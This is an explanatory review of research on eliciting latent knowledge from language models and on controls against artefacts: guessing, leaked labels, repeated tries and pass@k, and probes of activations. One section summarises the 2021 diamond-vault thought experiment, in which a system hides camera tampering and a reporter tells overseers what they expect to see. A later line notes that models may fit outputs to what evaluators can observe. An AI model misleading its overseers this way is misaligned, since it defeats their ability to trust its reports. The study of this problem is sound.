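# Eliciting latent knowledge from language models and measuring whether the gains are real

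## What it means for a model to know more than it says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it learns many facts about the world from the large body of writing it is trained on. Its answers to questions are only a rough measure of what it knows, because a model that gives a wrong answer to one wording of a question may give the right answer to another wording, on a second try, or after writing out some reasoning. Elicitation means getting a model to state or use knowledge it already has. Researchers have attempted it with tuned prompts, small classifiers that read the network's internal state, and automatic procedures that test a single model with thousands of questions.

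*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives practical and safety reasons for caring whether a model knows more than it says. If a model stores facts that it fails to use, finding a way to surface them may make it more reliable. Facts that nobody has yet seen in its outputs, such as sensitive information, could also come out later at a bad moment. But most elicitation procedures add information of their own, so what looks like the model's knowledge may come entirely from the procedure.

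### How a fixed model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Given the tokens so far, the network uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. In a step called sampling, the software around the network draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the network again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible outcomes as a tree in which every token opens many continuations, and a conversation follows one path through it.

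A setting known as the temperature governs how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to Canberra, 0.3 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne. At temperature 1, it names the wrong city 40% of the time on average. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Canberra approaches 1. If the model had instead given Sydney the highest probability, it would almost always answer Sydney at temperatures near zero, and Canberra would appear occasionally only at higher temperatures.

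Even at temperature zero, answers from a commercial service vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the last digits can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

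Rewording a prompt changes the model's probabilities from the first token on. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg".

One conversation is only one sample of a model's possible replies under one prompt. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because no single object determined the earlier answers. A factual question does have a right answer, but one reply still doesn't establish whether the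 model knows it. The model may reply wrongly despite having the fact, or correctly by luck.

A fixed model is a language model whose weights do not change while someone is questioning it. The model in an ordinary chat is fixed because its weights stay the same while the user's text and its own replies are added to the context, the text that the network reads at each step. Each new conversation starts from the same place as the last. Shanahan and colleagues mention a model whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Without web access, such a model may well name France, the 2018 winners, as the reigning champions.

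A model's parametric knowledge is what it can draw from only its weights (also called parameters), without search, tools or documents. Testers isolate it with closed-book questions. The 2026 benchmark described in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, for example, gives the model only the question. Reasoning that the model writes out before it answers still counts as parametric, because it comes from the same weights. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) suggest that a model may more easily recall that Canberra is Australia's capital if it first goes through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital.

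### Three meanings of "the model knows this"

Researchers have used the word "know" loosely. Fierro and colleagues compared five definitions from philosophy with the field's practice and found that the two often don't match. One definition treats knowledge as true belief, where a belief has to cohere with other beliefs. Under this definition, a language model knows a true proposition if it gives high confidence, relative to the alternatives, to that proposition and everything that follows from it, and holds no belief that contradicts it. No experiment can check everything that follows from a proposition, so researchers have used weaker tests, which correspond to three meanings of "the model knows this".

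The simplest criterion for saying that a model knows a fact is that it states the fact when asked. Much early work required only that a model fill in one blank correctly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It samples eight responses to each question and computes a grade, $g(q) = c/(c+i)$, where $c$ is the number of correct responses and $i$ the number of incorrect ones. A model counts as knowing a fact if the grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four questions about it. For example, two questions might ask for the capital of Australia in different wordings, and two might ask which country has Canberra as its capital. The test includes the reversed questions because a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer questions about B, as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes.

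Under a more generous definition, a model knows a fact if some prompt gets it to state that fact. Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model reproduces it in at least one of two settings close to its training text. One is a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, and the other is the same passage with a direct question in place of its final sentence. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires success on every question. Without some limit on the prompts, every fact would qualify, because any working model will produce "Canberra" when told to repeat the word. Calderon and colleagues therefore keep the answer out of the passage.

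The number of tries needs a limit too. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits a model with latent knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 samples contains the term's catalogue identifier. This is defensible for a long code that a random guess would almost never match. On yes-or-no questions, the same rule would credit a model that guessed at random with knowing nearly every answer.

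The remaining meaning is that the model's activations carry the fact. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between reading a text and giving out probabilities, and a probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from them, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They take a question, pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, and let a scoring method rate both. Knowledge under that method is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

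$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

External scoring methods may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by more than chance would explain. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) takes a philosophical approach to a similar question and proposes the term "tacit knowledge" for what a model's inner workings may contain.

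A chat user never sees token probabilities, but they are part of the model's output. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit knowledge, which one gets by sampling answers to well-chosen prompts, from implicit knowledge, which any algorithm with access to the probabilities can extract. For example, one can compare the probability of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" after a lead-in that announces a true statement with its probability after one that announces a false statement. Sampling is a poor substitute for this access, because it takes on the order of $1/p$ samples to see a continuation of probability $p$ even once. Gekhman and colleagues count the probabilities as external, so a model has hidden knowledge in their sense only if its internal states reveal more than these probability-based methods do as well.

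Canberra shows how the three meanings come apart. Imagine a model that answers "Sydney" to the plain question. It does not know the capital in the sense of stating it when asked. Now give it an unfinished passage: Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the seat of government, so Australia built a new city between them and named it. If the model continues with "Canberra", some prompt does bring the fact out. (The passage also rules out the two most tempting wrong answers, and that help has to come off the model's credit.)

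Now suppose a model also fails on the passage and on every other prompt anyone has tried. Its probabilities for the plain question are 0.5 for Sydney, 0.3 for Canberra, 0.15 for Melbourne and 0.05 for Perth. Canberra ranks above two of the three wrong answers, so $K$ is 2/3. A probe that reads the activations for each candidate answer ranks Canberra above all three, so $K$ measured with the probe is 1. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than every external method over many facts, the model has hidden knowledge, provided the probe was not trained on the tested facts. Gekhman and colleagues include this condition in their definition.

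A model can hold a fact and still answer wrongly. EleutherAI's project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* attributes this to the training task. Models learn to predict text, and because people often write false things, the most likely continuation is not always true. Later training can also interfere, and Hongler and colleagues note that a model may refuse a question that its earlier version could have answered. A model may also fail to recall a fact it learned in one form when it is asked about it in another.

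The boundary between the last two meanings can shift. Calderon and colleagues suggest that what seems accessible only through a model's internals may be a stored fact that the right prompt would bring out. In practice, whether knowledge counts as hidden always depends on which prompts people have tried.

### The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from the Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. Some plans would lead to a picture of a safe diamond because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering, but its human overseers see only the picture. They therefore add a reporter, a part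 of the network that answers questions, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reports what the system itself represents. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the picture. Both give the same answers on the training cases, so training does not favour the direct translator, and it favours the human simulator where the human labels contain mistakes.

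Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Much of their concern is with future systems whose knowledge people could not check. They don't formally define knowledge and leave hard cases to human judgment. The empirical question about today's language models is narrower. Given a fixed model and questions with checkable answers, how much more correct knowledge does a procedure obtain than plain asking does?

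The 2021 problem is hard because it has no answer key, so success on questions that do have one is limited evidence that a method solves it. A probe trained on labels from an atlas may pick out true capitals and still fail on questions that nobody can label. The original problem remains wherever there is no key and someone has to grade by impression. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) says that a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs fit what the evaluator can currently observe.

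### Extraction gain

Many of these procedures are extraction pipelines, which question a model repeatedly and collect, filter and merge its answers. Their raw output is always large, so its size is a poor measure of how well they work. A better measure is the extraction gain, which is the correct, distinct knowledge a pipeline obtains beyond what a simpler method gets from the same model with the same budget. If $C(m, b)$ is the set of distinct correct statements that method $m$ gets from the model with a budget of $b$ tokens or calls, the gain is the number of statements in $C(\text{pipeline}, b)$ that are missing from $C(\text{simple method}, b)$.

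Suppose a pipeline makes 1,000 calls to a model and returns 600 statements about Australia. Merging the rewordings leaves 400, of which 300 are true. Another 1,000 calls that simply ask the same model for facts about Australia yield 260 distinct true statements, 240 of which the pipeline also found. The extraction gain is the 60 true statements that only the pipeline found, a tenth of the number it originally returned. Plain asking found 20 that the pipeline missed, so the pipeline's net advantage is 40. In an experiment with a fixed set of questions, the equivalent of the extraction gain is the number of questions that only the more elaborate method answers correctly when both methods have the same budget.

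Even those 60 may be spurious. The output of a fixed model depends on its weights, on the prompt and on chance, and a pipeline or a probe then adds the choices of its designers: labels, rules for merging and counting, a way of grading. Only the weights hold the model's knowledge. Any of the rest can produce an artefact, an apparent gain that comes from the procedure, and experimenters need controls, comparison runs that would show the same gain if it were one. False gains arise in five ways:

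- The prompt supplies the answer, either outright or through hints that leave few candidates standing.
- Training labels teach the answer to a probe or a tuned prompt, a risk that grows with the power of the classifier, since some classifiers, as *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) points out, can learn much of a task on their own.
- Many tries hit the answer by luck, which is why Ma and Hewitt extract a single answer from each response before they look for the correct one in it.
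- The tally includes duplicates or errors, so that "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" pass for two discoveries and an unchecked falsehood for a third.
- The judge, whether a person or another language model, prefers the output for reasons other than its truth, such as length, fluency or a confident tone.

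## Better prompts, repeated tries and the problem of guessing

Guessing distorted the scores on one of the earliest large tests of what language models know, which dates from 2019. Researchers raised those scores with better and better prompts for about two years before anyone measured how much of the rise came from the models.

### The LAMA test

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues wrote facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For each relation they wrote one template by hand ("Dante was born in ___") and gave it to BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first in a vocabulary of about 21,000. They named the test LAMA, for LAnguage Model Analysis. Its largest part holds 34,039 facts about 41 relations,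 taken from the public database Wikidata. The smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of them right and the larger 32.3%.

Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound, because a model may know facts that a single, poorly worded template fails to elicit. But a lower bound also implies that the model knows at least this much, and their own baseline cast doubt on that. The baseline always gives the most common answer for each relation, and it scores 22.0%. On one-to-one relations such as capitals, where answers rarely repeat, it scores 1.8% and the larger BERT scores 74.5%, so BERT did know many capitals. But those relations make up fewer than 1,000 of the facts, and over the whole test BERT scored only about ten points higher than the baseline.

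### Prompts that learn the common answers

Other teams then looked for better templates. One mined and paraphrased candidates from text. Another, with a method called AutoPrompt, let a program search for any string of tokens that raised the score. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went a step further with OptiPrompt. A model converts every token into a list of numbers, a vector, before processing it, and OptiPrompt adjusts these vectors directly, so the best prompt need not correspond to any words. The model's weights stay fixed. For a relation $r$ with training facts $D_r$, the method looks for the prompt $t_r$ that minimises

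$$-\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P(o \mid t_r(s)),$$

that is, the prompt that makes the right object $o$ as probable as possible for each subject $s$. Zhong and colleagues had 1,000 facts per relation for this, none of them in LAMA. OptiPrompt raised BERT's score from 31.1% to 48.6%.

Keeping the test facts out of the training facts isn't enough of a precaution. Dante's birthplace doesn't reveal John Donne's, but the training facts still show which answers are common. French is the answer to 60% of the native-language questions, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. A prompt that makes the model answer "French" for everyone will do well on the native-language questions without drawing on any knowledge of the people. With one AutoPrompt string for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", BERT answers "bishop" for every subject in the test.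 Even a tiny edit can shift the answers towards a common one. Changing the end of the template from "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___" raises the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, while the true share is 27.3%.

To test how well optimised prompts could score without any stored facts, Zhong and colleagues ran the same optimisation on a version of BERT with random weights. On a slightly reduced version of the test, OptiPrompt still got 19.9% right, against 50.8% with the real BERT. Nearly all the correct answers from the random network were the most common answer for their relation. AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but this doesn't rule out guessing. Searching for words in a random network is hard, so the search may simply have failed. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for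 six relations.

One can't just subtract 19.9 from 50.8, because BERT may also know some of the facts that the random network guessed. Zhong and colleagues therefore split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if either a randomly initialised BERT trained on the training facts (they tried two variants) or a simple word-counting classifier can predict it, and hard otherwise. The classifier, which contains no language model, gets 24.6% of the whole test right, partly by using clues such as the maker's name in "BMW M Coupe".

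| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's gain over the hand-written prompts shrinks to only 2.4 points on the hard facts. OptiPrompt's gain is still 8.7 points, so it probably did elicit some facts that the hand-written prompts missed. That figure may be too high, because Zhong and colleagues could not rule out subtler patterns in the training facts that would make some of the hard ones guessable.

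In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation occurring equally often. The five most common answers cover 48% of LAMA's questions on average but under 8% of WIKI-UNI's. Yet BERT's five most frequent answers made up almost as much of its output on WIKI-UNI (52%) as on LAMA (58%). With the hand-written prompts, BERT's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

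They also blanked out the subject, leaving "___ was born in ___", and recorded what BERT put in the second blank. For more than half of the relations, these answers correlated above 0.6 with the ones BERT gave when the subject was present. Prompts scored higher when their subjectless answers were distributed more like the answers in LAMA. When the task was to name where people had worked, "used to work in" got 11.0% right and "was born in" got 40.3%, even though the second prompt is about birthplace.

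Cao and colleagues concluded that such models are not reliable stores of facts. Their conclusion about reliability is fair, but BERT's 16.5% is still well above the score of under 2% that a constant guess would get on WIKI-UNI. Some of the drop may also come from rarer answers, since Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better on objects mentioned often in its training text.

Prompts can also help in cruder ways. When Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question, BERT's precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, mostly because it more often named the right type of thing, such as a city or a religion. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up in BERT's ranking about as often as it moved down. Adding a retrieved passage raised precision by 29.3 points when the passage contained the answer and lowered it by 2.1 points when it didn't.

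### A constant guess in 2026

A guesser that gives the same answer for every subject is about the simplest control there is, but people still leave it out. *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, a self-published preprint from July 2026, describes an attempt to extract facts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. For each of six relations, the method learns from 2,000 known pairs to map the model's activations for a subject to those for the matching object. It then looks for the nearest of 16,648 candidate entities. For native language, the right answer was among the top ten for 89.6% of unseen subjects. The reported baseline, which skips the learned step, scores 0.0%, but a fixed list of ten common languages would have been a much stronger baseline.

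A second stage, meant to catch errors, checks each proposed fact against a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by relations, with the relation in question hidden. A proposed fact passes only if at least two independent chains of other facts connect its subject to its object. For native language, all 55 proposed facts that passed were correct.

The preprint then withdraws this result because of a later run that proposed "French" as every subject's language. Sixty-three of those proposals passed the same check, and 88.9% of the 63 were correct. Proposing "United States" as everyone's citizenship passed 86 times, with 66.3% correct. The check detected whether a person had some connection to France, as many people in the data whose language is French do. Compared with these constant guesses, none of the six relations met the success criteria set in advance.

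The check did better in an earlier test on made-up subjects. The method confidently proposed answers for 12 invented entities on all six relations, and the check accepted none of the 72. This shows that the check can stop a fabrication that has no support at all, but it has little bearing on the 55 correct answers. An invented person presumably has no facts in the graph, so there were no chains to find, whereas real people have plenty of loosely related ones.

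Three more results in the preprint shrank or disappeared under better comparisons. One technique split the activations into thousands of features, 41 of which matched known categories. Random directions produced 23 matches under the same rule, and neither set produced any under a stricter one. A search for single neurons that write particular programming terms succeeded on all 13 targets, but it covered about 396,000 directions while the random comparison covered only 500. The advantage disappeared when the comparison was equally wide. Most of the improvement from a new retrieval method came from having a second method of any kind.

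Some of the effect remained after the common answers were excluded. A sweep over 62,000 subjects gave 696 facts, compared with 32 when the same procedure paired the activations with the wrong subjects and 1 when it used random directions. Outside sources could confirm or refute only 107 of 400 sampled facts, and 90.7% of those 107 were correct. This is decent evidence of a modest effect in one small model. According to the preprint, a random comparison "must be as lucky as your search was", and that advice also applies to anyone who asks a model the same question many times.

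### How luck grows with the number of tries

Testing a model with many prompts also gives it many tries at the answer. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested models with many prompts per fact and concluded that they hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count knowledge as accessible if any one of a set of rewordings, instructions or sampling settings yields the right answer. They used 30 rewordings per question and checked that the rewordings did not themselves make the answer more likely, which rules out leaked hints but not luck. If each of 30 independent tries has a 5% chance of being right by accident, at least one will be right 79% of the time. For the median question they classed as accessible, only 17% of the rewordings produced a correct answer in one model and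 13% in another. Whether that beats chance depends on how many plausible answers a question has.

In general, if a single try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that knows nothing and guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has $p = 0.25$. Its chance of being right at least once is 25% after one try, 58% after three, and $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, after ten. Using free-form answers makes guessing take more tries but doesn't remove the problem. With 30 possible answers, a random guesser needs about 90 tries to reach 95%.

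This probability is what researchers call pass@k. They rarely know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers to a question, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The usual estimate comes from work on computer code by Mark Chen and colleagues in 2021, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, adopted it for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers:

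$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 sampled answers are correct and $k$ is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, 56 miss both correct ones, so the estimate is $1-56/252$, or 0.78. Substituting the observed share of correct answers, 0.2, for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.67. This shortcut is too low on average because sampling noise in the share raises the average of $(1-p)^k$. The estimate with the fraction is unbiased, but it measures how often at least one of the $k$ tries succeeds, including by luck.

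Researchers then average over questions, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes, and this average can favour a model that answers inconsistently. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one try, but with ten tries the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%.

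Researchers still use such scores as evidence of latent ability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (November 2026) takes one success in eight tries as a sign that the model's possible outputs include a correct line of reasoning. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the same measure to study parametric knowledge, but notes that the measure ignores how a model spreads its probability over responses. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 answers per question in their search for hidden knowledge.

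### Whether further training adds knowledge or only makes it easier to reach

The biggest dispute over pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model is updated to make the solutions that pass more likely. This changes the model's weights, but if it only makes rare correct solutions common, it has elicited an ability that the base model (the model before this training) already had.

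Yue and colleagues concluded that this is mostly what happens. They compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try or a few, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its accuracy on unseen competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3% at one try but lowered its score at 256 tries from 69.1% to 63.9%. Models can gain new ability from training on solutions written by a stronger model. One model trained this way stayed above its base model at every number of tries.

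The base model overtakes trained models less consistently than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. When they compared six training algorithms on the same competition problems, three of the resulting models scored slightly above the base model at 256 tries and three scored slightly below it. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly above it.

Luck could account for some of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A base model got 23 of the problems right at least once, and its trained version got 19. Random guessing with 1,024 tries per problem would also get about 19 right. Models don't guess evenly over the range, so their luck could be better or worse than that, but the number of solved problems alone can't show how many were lucky guesses.

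Yue and colleagues knew about this problem and included programming tasks, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. They saw the same trend there. For AIME, they asked a model to answer without reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems by hand. They found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases that the base model had solved, and in four of six for the trained model. For school-level problems in GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they make it hard to attribute all of the base models' rare successes to luck.

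Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, disagree. They keep the formula for pass@k but replace $c$ with the number of responses in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They call the result CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out). There were too many solutions for people to read, so a judge model with 8 billion parameters graded each one several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data ended. Two easier benchmarks showed little difference, and a fifth, with many physics problems, showed no improvement from training.

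This doesn't fit easily with the hand-read solutions, where base and trained models looked about equally sound, though the models and graders were different. A judge model also brings back the problem of repeated tries, since a model gets credit for a question if the judge accepts one flawed solution among a thousand. Wen and colleagues tried to limit this with a strict version that requires every grading of a solution to agree, and they checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Wrongly rejected solutions may matter more here. If the judge rejects sound but untidy solutions, and base models write more of those, the gap will look larger than it is.

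Dragoi and colleagues leave the reasoning unread and ask for reliability instead. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of the sampled answers is correct. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

As $k$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to values of $\tau$ close to zero, so pass@k increasingly measures whether a model ever gets a problem right. On a set of probability problems with just 30 different answers, the base model reached a perfect score after 8,192 tries. On harder problems of the same kind, it beat the trained models at very small $\tau$, but its score dropped sharply once $\tau$ reached 2.5%. Random guessing among 30 answers is right 3.3% of the time, so a success rate below that is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. Averaged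 over five types of problem, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 22.7% after one common form of training.

A high threshold excludes the latent knowledge that the search is meant to find. A model that holds a fact but produces it in only one answer out of 50 gets no credit for it at a threshold of 20%. The threshold has to be just above the rate of lucky guesses, which differs from question to question. One could estimate that rate by grading a model's answers to one question against the key for another question of the same type, a version of the wrong-subject comparison from the 2026 preprint.

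Most of the 2026 work deals with guessing by choosing tests and $k$ more carefully. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 tries, because more tries give flawed reasoning too many chances to reach the correct answer. *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a training method, leaves out multiple-choice tests for the same reason. Its trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 128 tries on four mathematics benchmarks, but on a test of general reasoning the base model caught up by the fourth try. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly contradicts Yue and colleagues.

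Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes an explanation for how training could stop a model from solving problems that its base version can solve. The losses should occur on problems where the base model succeeds in fewer than 10% of tries but often enough that 256 tries will probably produce a solution. Training typically samples a small group of solutions per problem. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight contains no correct solution in 92% of cases, so training has nothing to reinforce, while updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied. Zhou found such losses in a study of 3,000 problems. A modified training method, which keeps the model close to its base version on problems where eight trial answers all fail, improved scores with one try and with many.

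This supports Yue and colleagues' narrower point that training can make some correct answers harder to reach. But the checker in Zhou's experiments accepts or rejects a solution without grading its reasoning. At success rates between 0.2% and 10%, lucky guesses look the same as knowledge the model rarely uses.

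## Reading answers from a model's internal activations

When a model gives the right answer once in a hundred tries, it's often impossible to tell from the count alone whether it knows the answer or got lucky. Researchers who can read the model's activations can instead show it candidate answers and check whether its internal state differs between right and wrong ones. This could also reveal facts that the model never puts into words. The main attempt to measure such hidden knowledge is *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues.

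### How *Inside-Out* scores a model

The score $K$ is the share of correct-wrong answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Different wordings of the correct answer count separately, and a tie does not count as the right order. A stricter score, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues use $K$ as their main measure because a single mislabelled answer can flip $K^*$.

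They compare three external scores. The simplest is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1 \ldots a_{i-1}).$$

Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer answers tend to score lower. The length-normalised score corrects for this by taking the $n$th root of the product. The remaining external score, P(True), comes from a separate prompt that shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks it to choose A for correct or B for incorrect. P(True) is the probability of A when only A and B are allowed. It tests whether the model recognises a correct answer, whereas the other two scores measure how readily the model would produce the answer itself.

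The internal score comes from a linear probe. The model reads the question and a candidate answer. The probe then computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and turns it into a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

They trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The greedy answer was the correct example. For the wrong example, they sampled 200 answers at temperature 2, high enough to produce mistakes even on familiar questions, and picked one of the mistakes at random. In an ordinary collection of a model's answers, most correct ones come from questions it knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe trained on such a collection might learn to detect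 whether the model knows the subject, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, scored the candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Correct | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
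| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" beats three wrong candidates and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so $K$ is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" beats three and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" beats two, which gives 5/8. The probe gets all eight pairs right, so its $K$ and $K^*$ are both 1.

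$K$ uses only the order of the scores, so it does not reflect how unsure the probe is. The probe gave "Volvo" an 8% chance of being correct and "BMW Group" 6.5%. The probe might also have learned that answers repeating a word from the question are often right, which would have been enough to solve this example.

### What the comparison found

The full study covered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with about 1,700 test questions for each. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each has a single clear answer that they considered hard to guess. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The correct answer didn't come up for 64% of questions, so they added it from the database. They used a judge model from another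 family to identify which candidates matched the database. Its accuracy was above 99% on 1,080 verdicts checked by hand.

The probe had a higher $K$ than the best external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to $K$ rising from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score. Llama's gap was small only against P(True), and the probe beat Llama's other two external scores by much more.

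For about 7% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked the correct answer that had been added to the candidates above every wrong one. A random ranking would seldom do this, since there were about 60 wrong candidates for every correct one. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and still almost never say it. Whether another prompt or some reasoning would elicit such answers is a separate question about the model's behaviour.

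They also used the probe to choose answers. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions on average. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Adding the true answer to the samples by hand raised accuracy to 32.0%, a relative gain over greedy decoding of about 52% on average across the models, but this isn't usable in practice because it requires already knowing the answer.

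The 12% gain is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge than the gap in $K$. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave 22.3% accuracy, and the probe added only 1.4 points to that. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the best external score. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained the least. Its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 23.7%, and answer probability alone gave 23.2%.

### What else the probe could have learned

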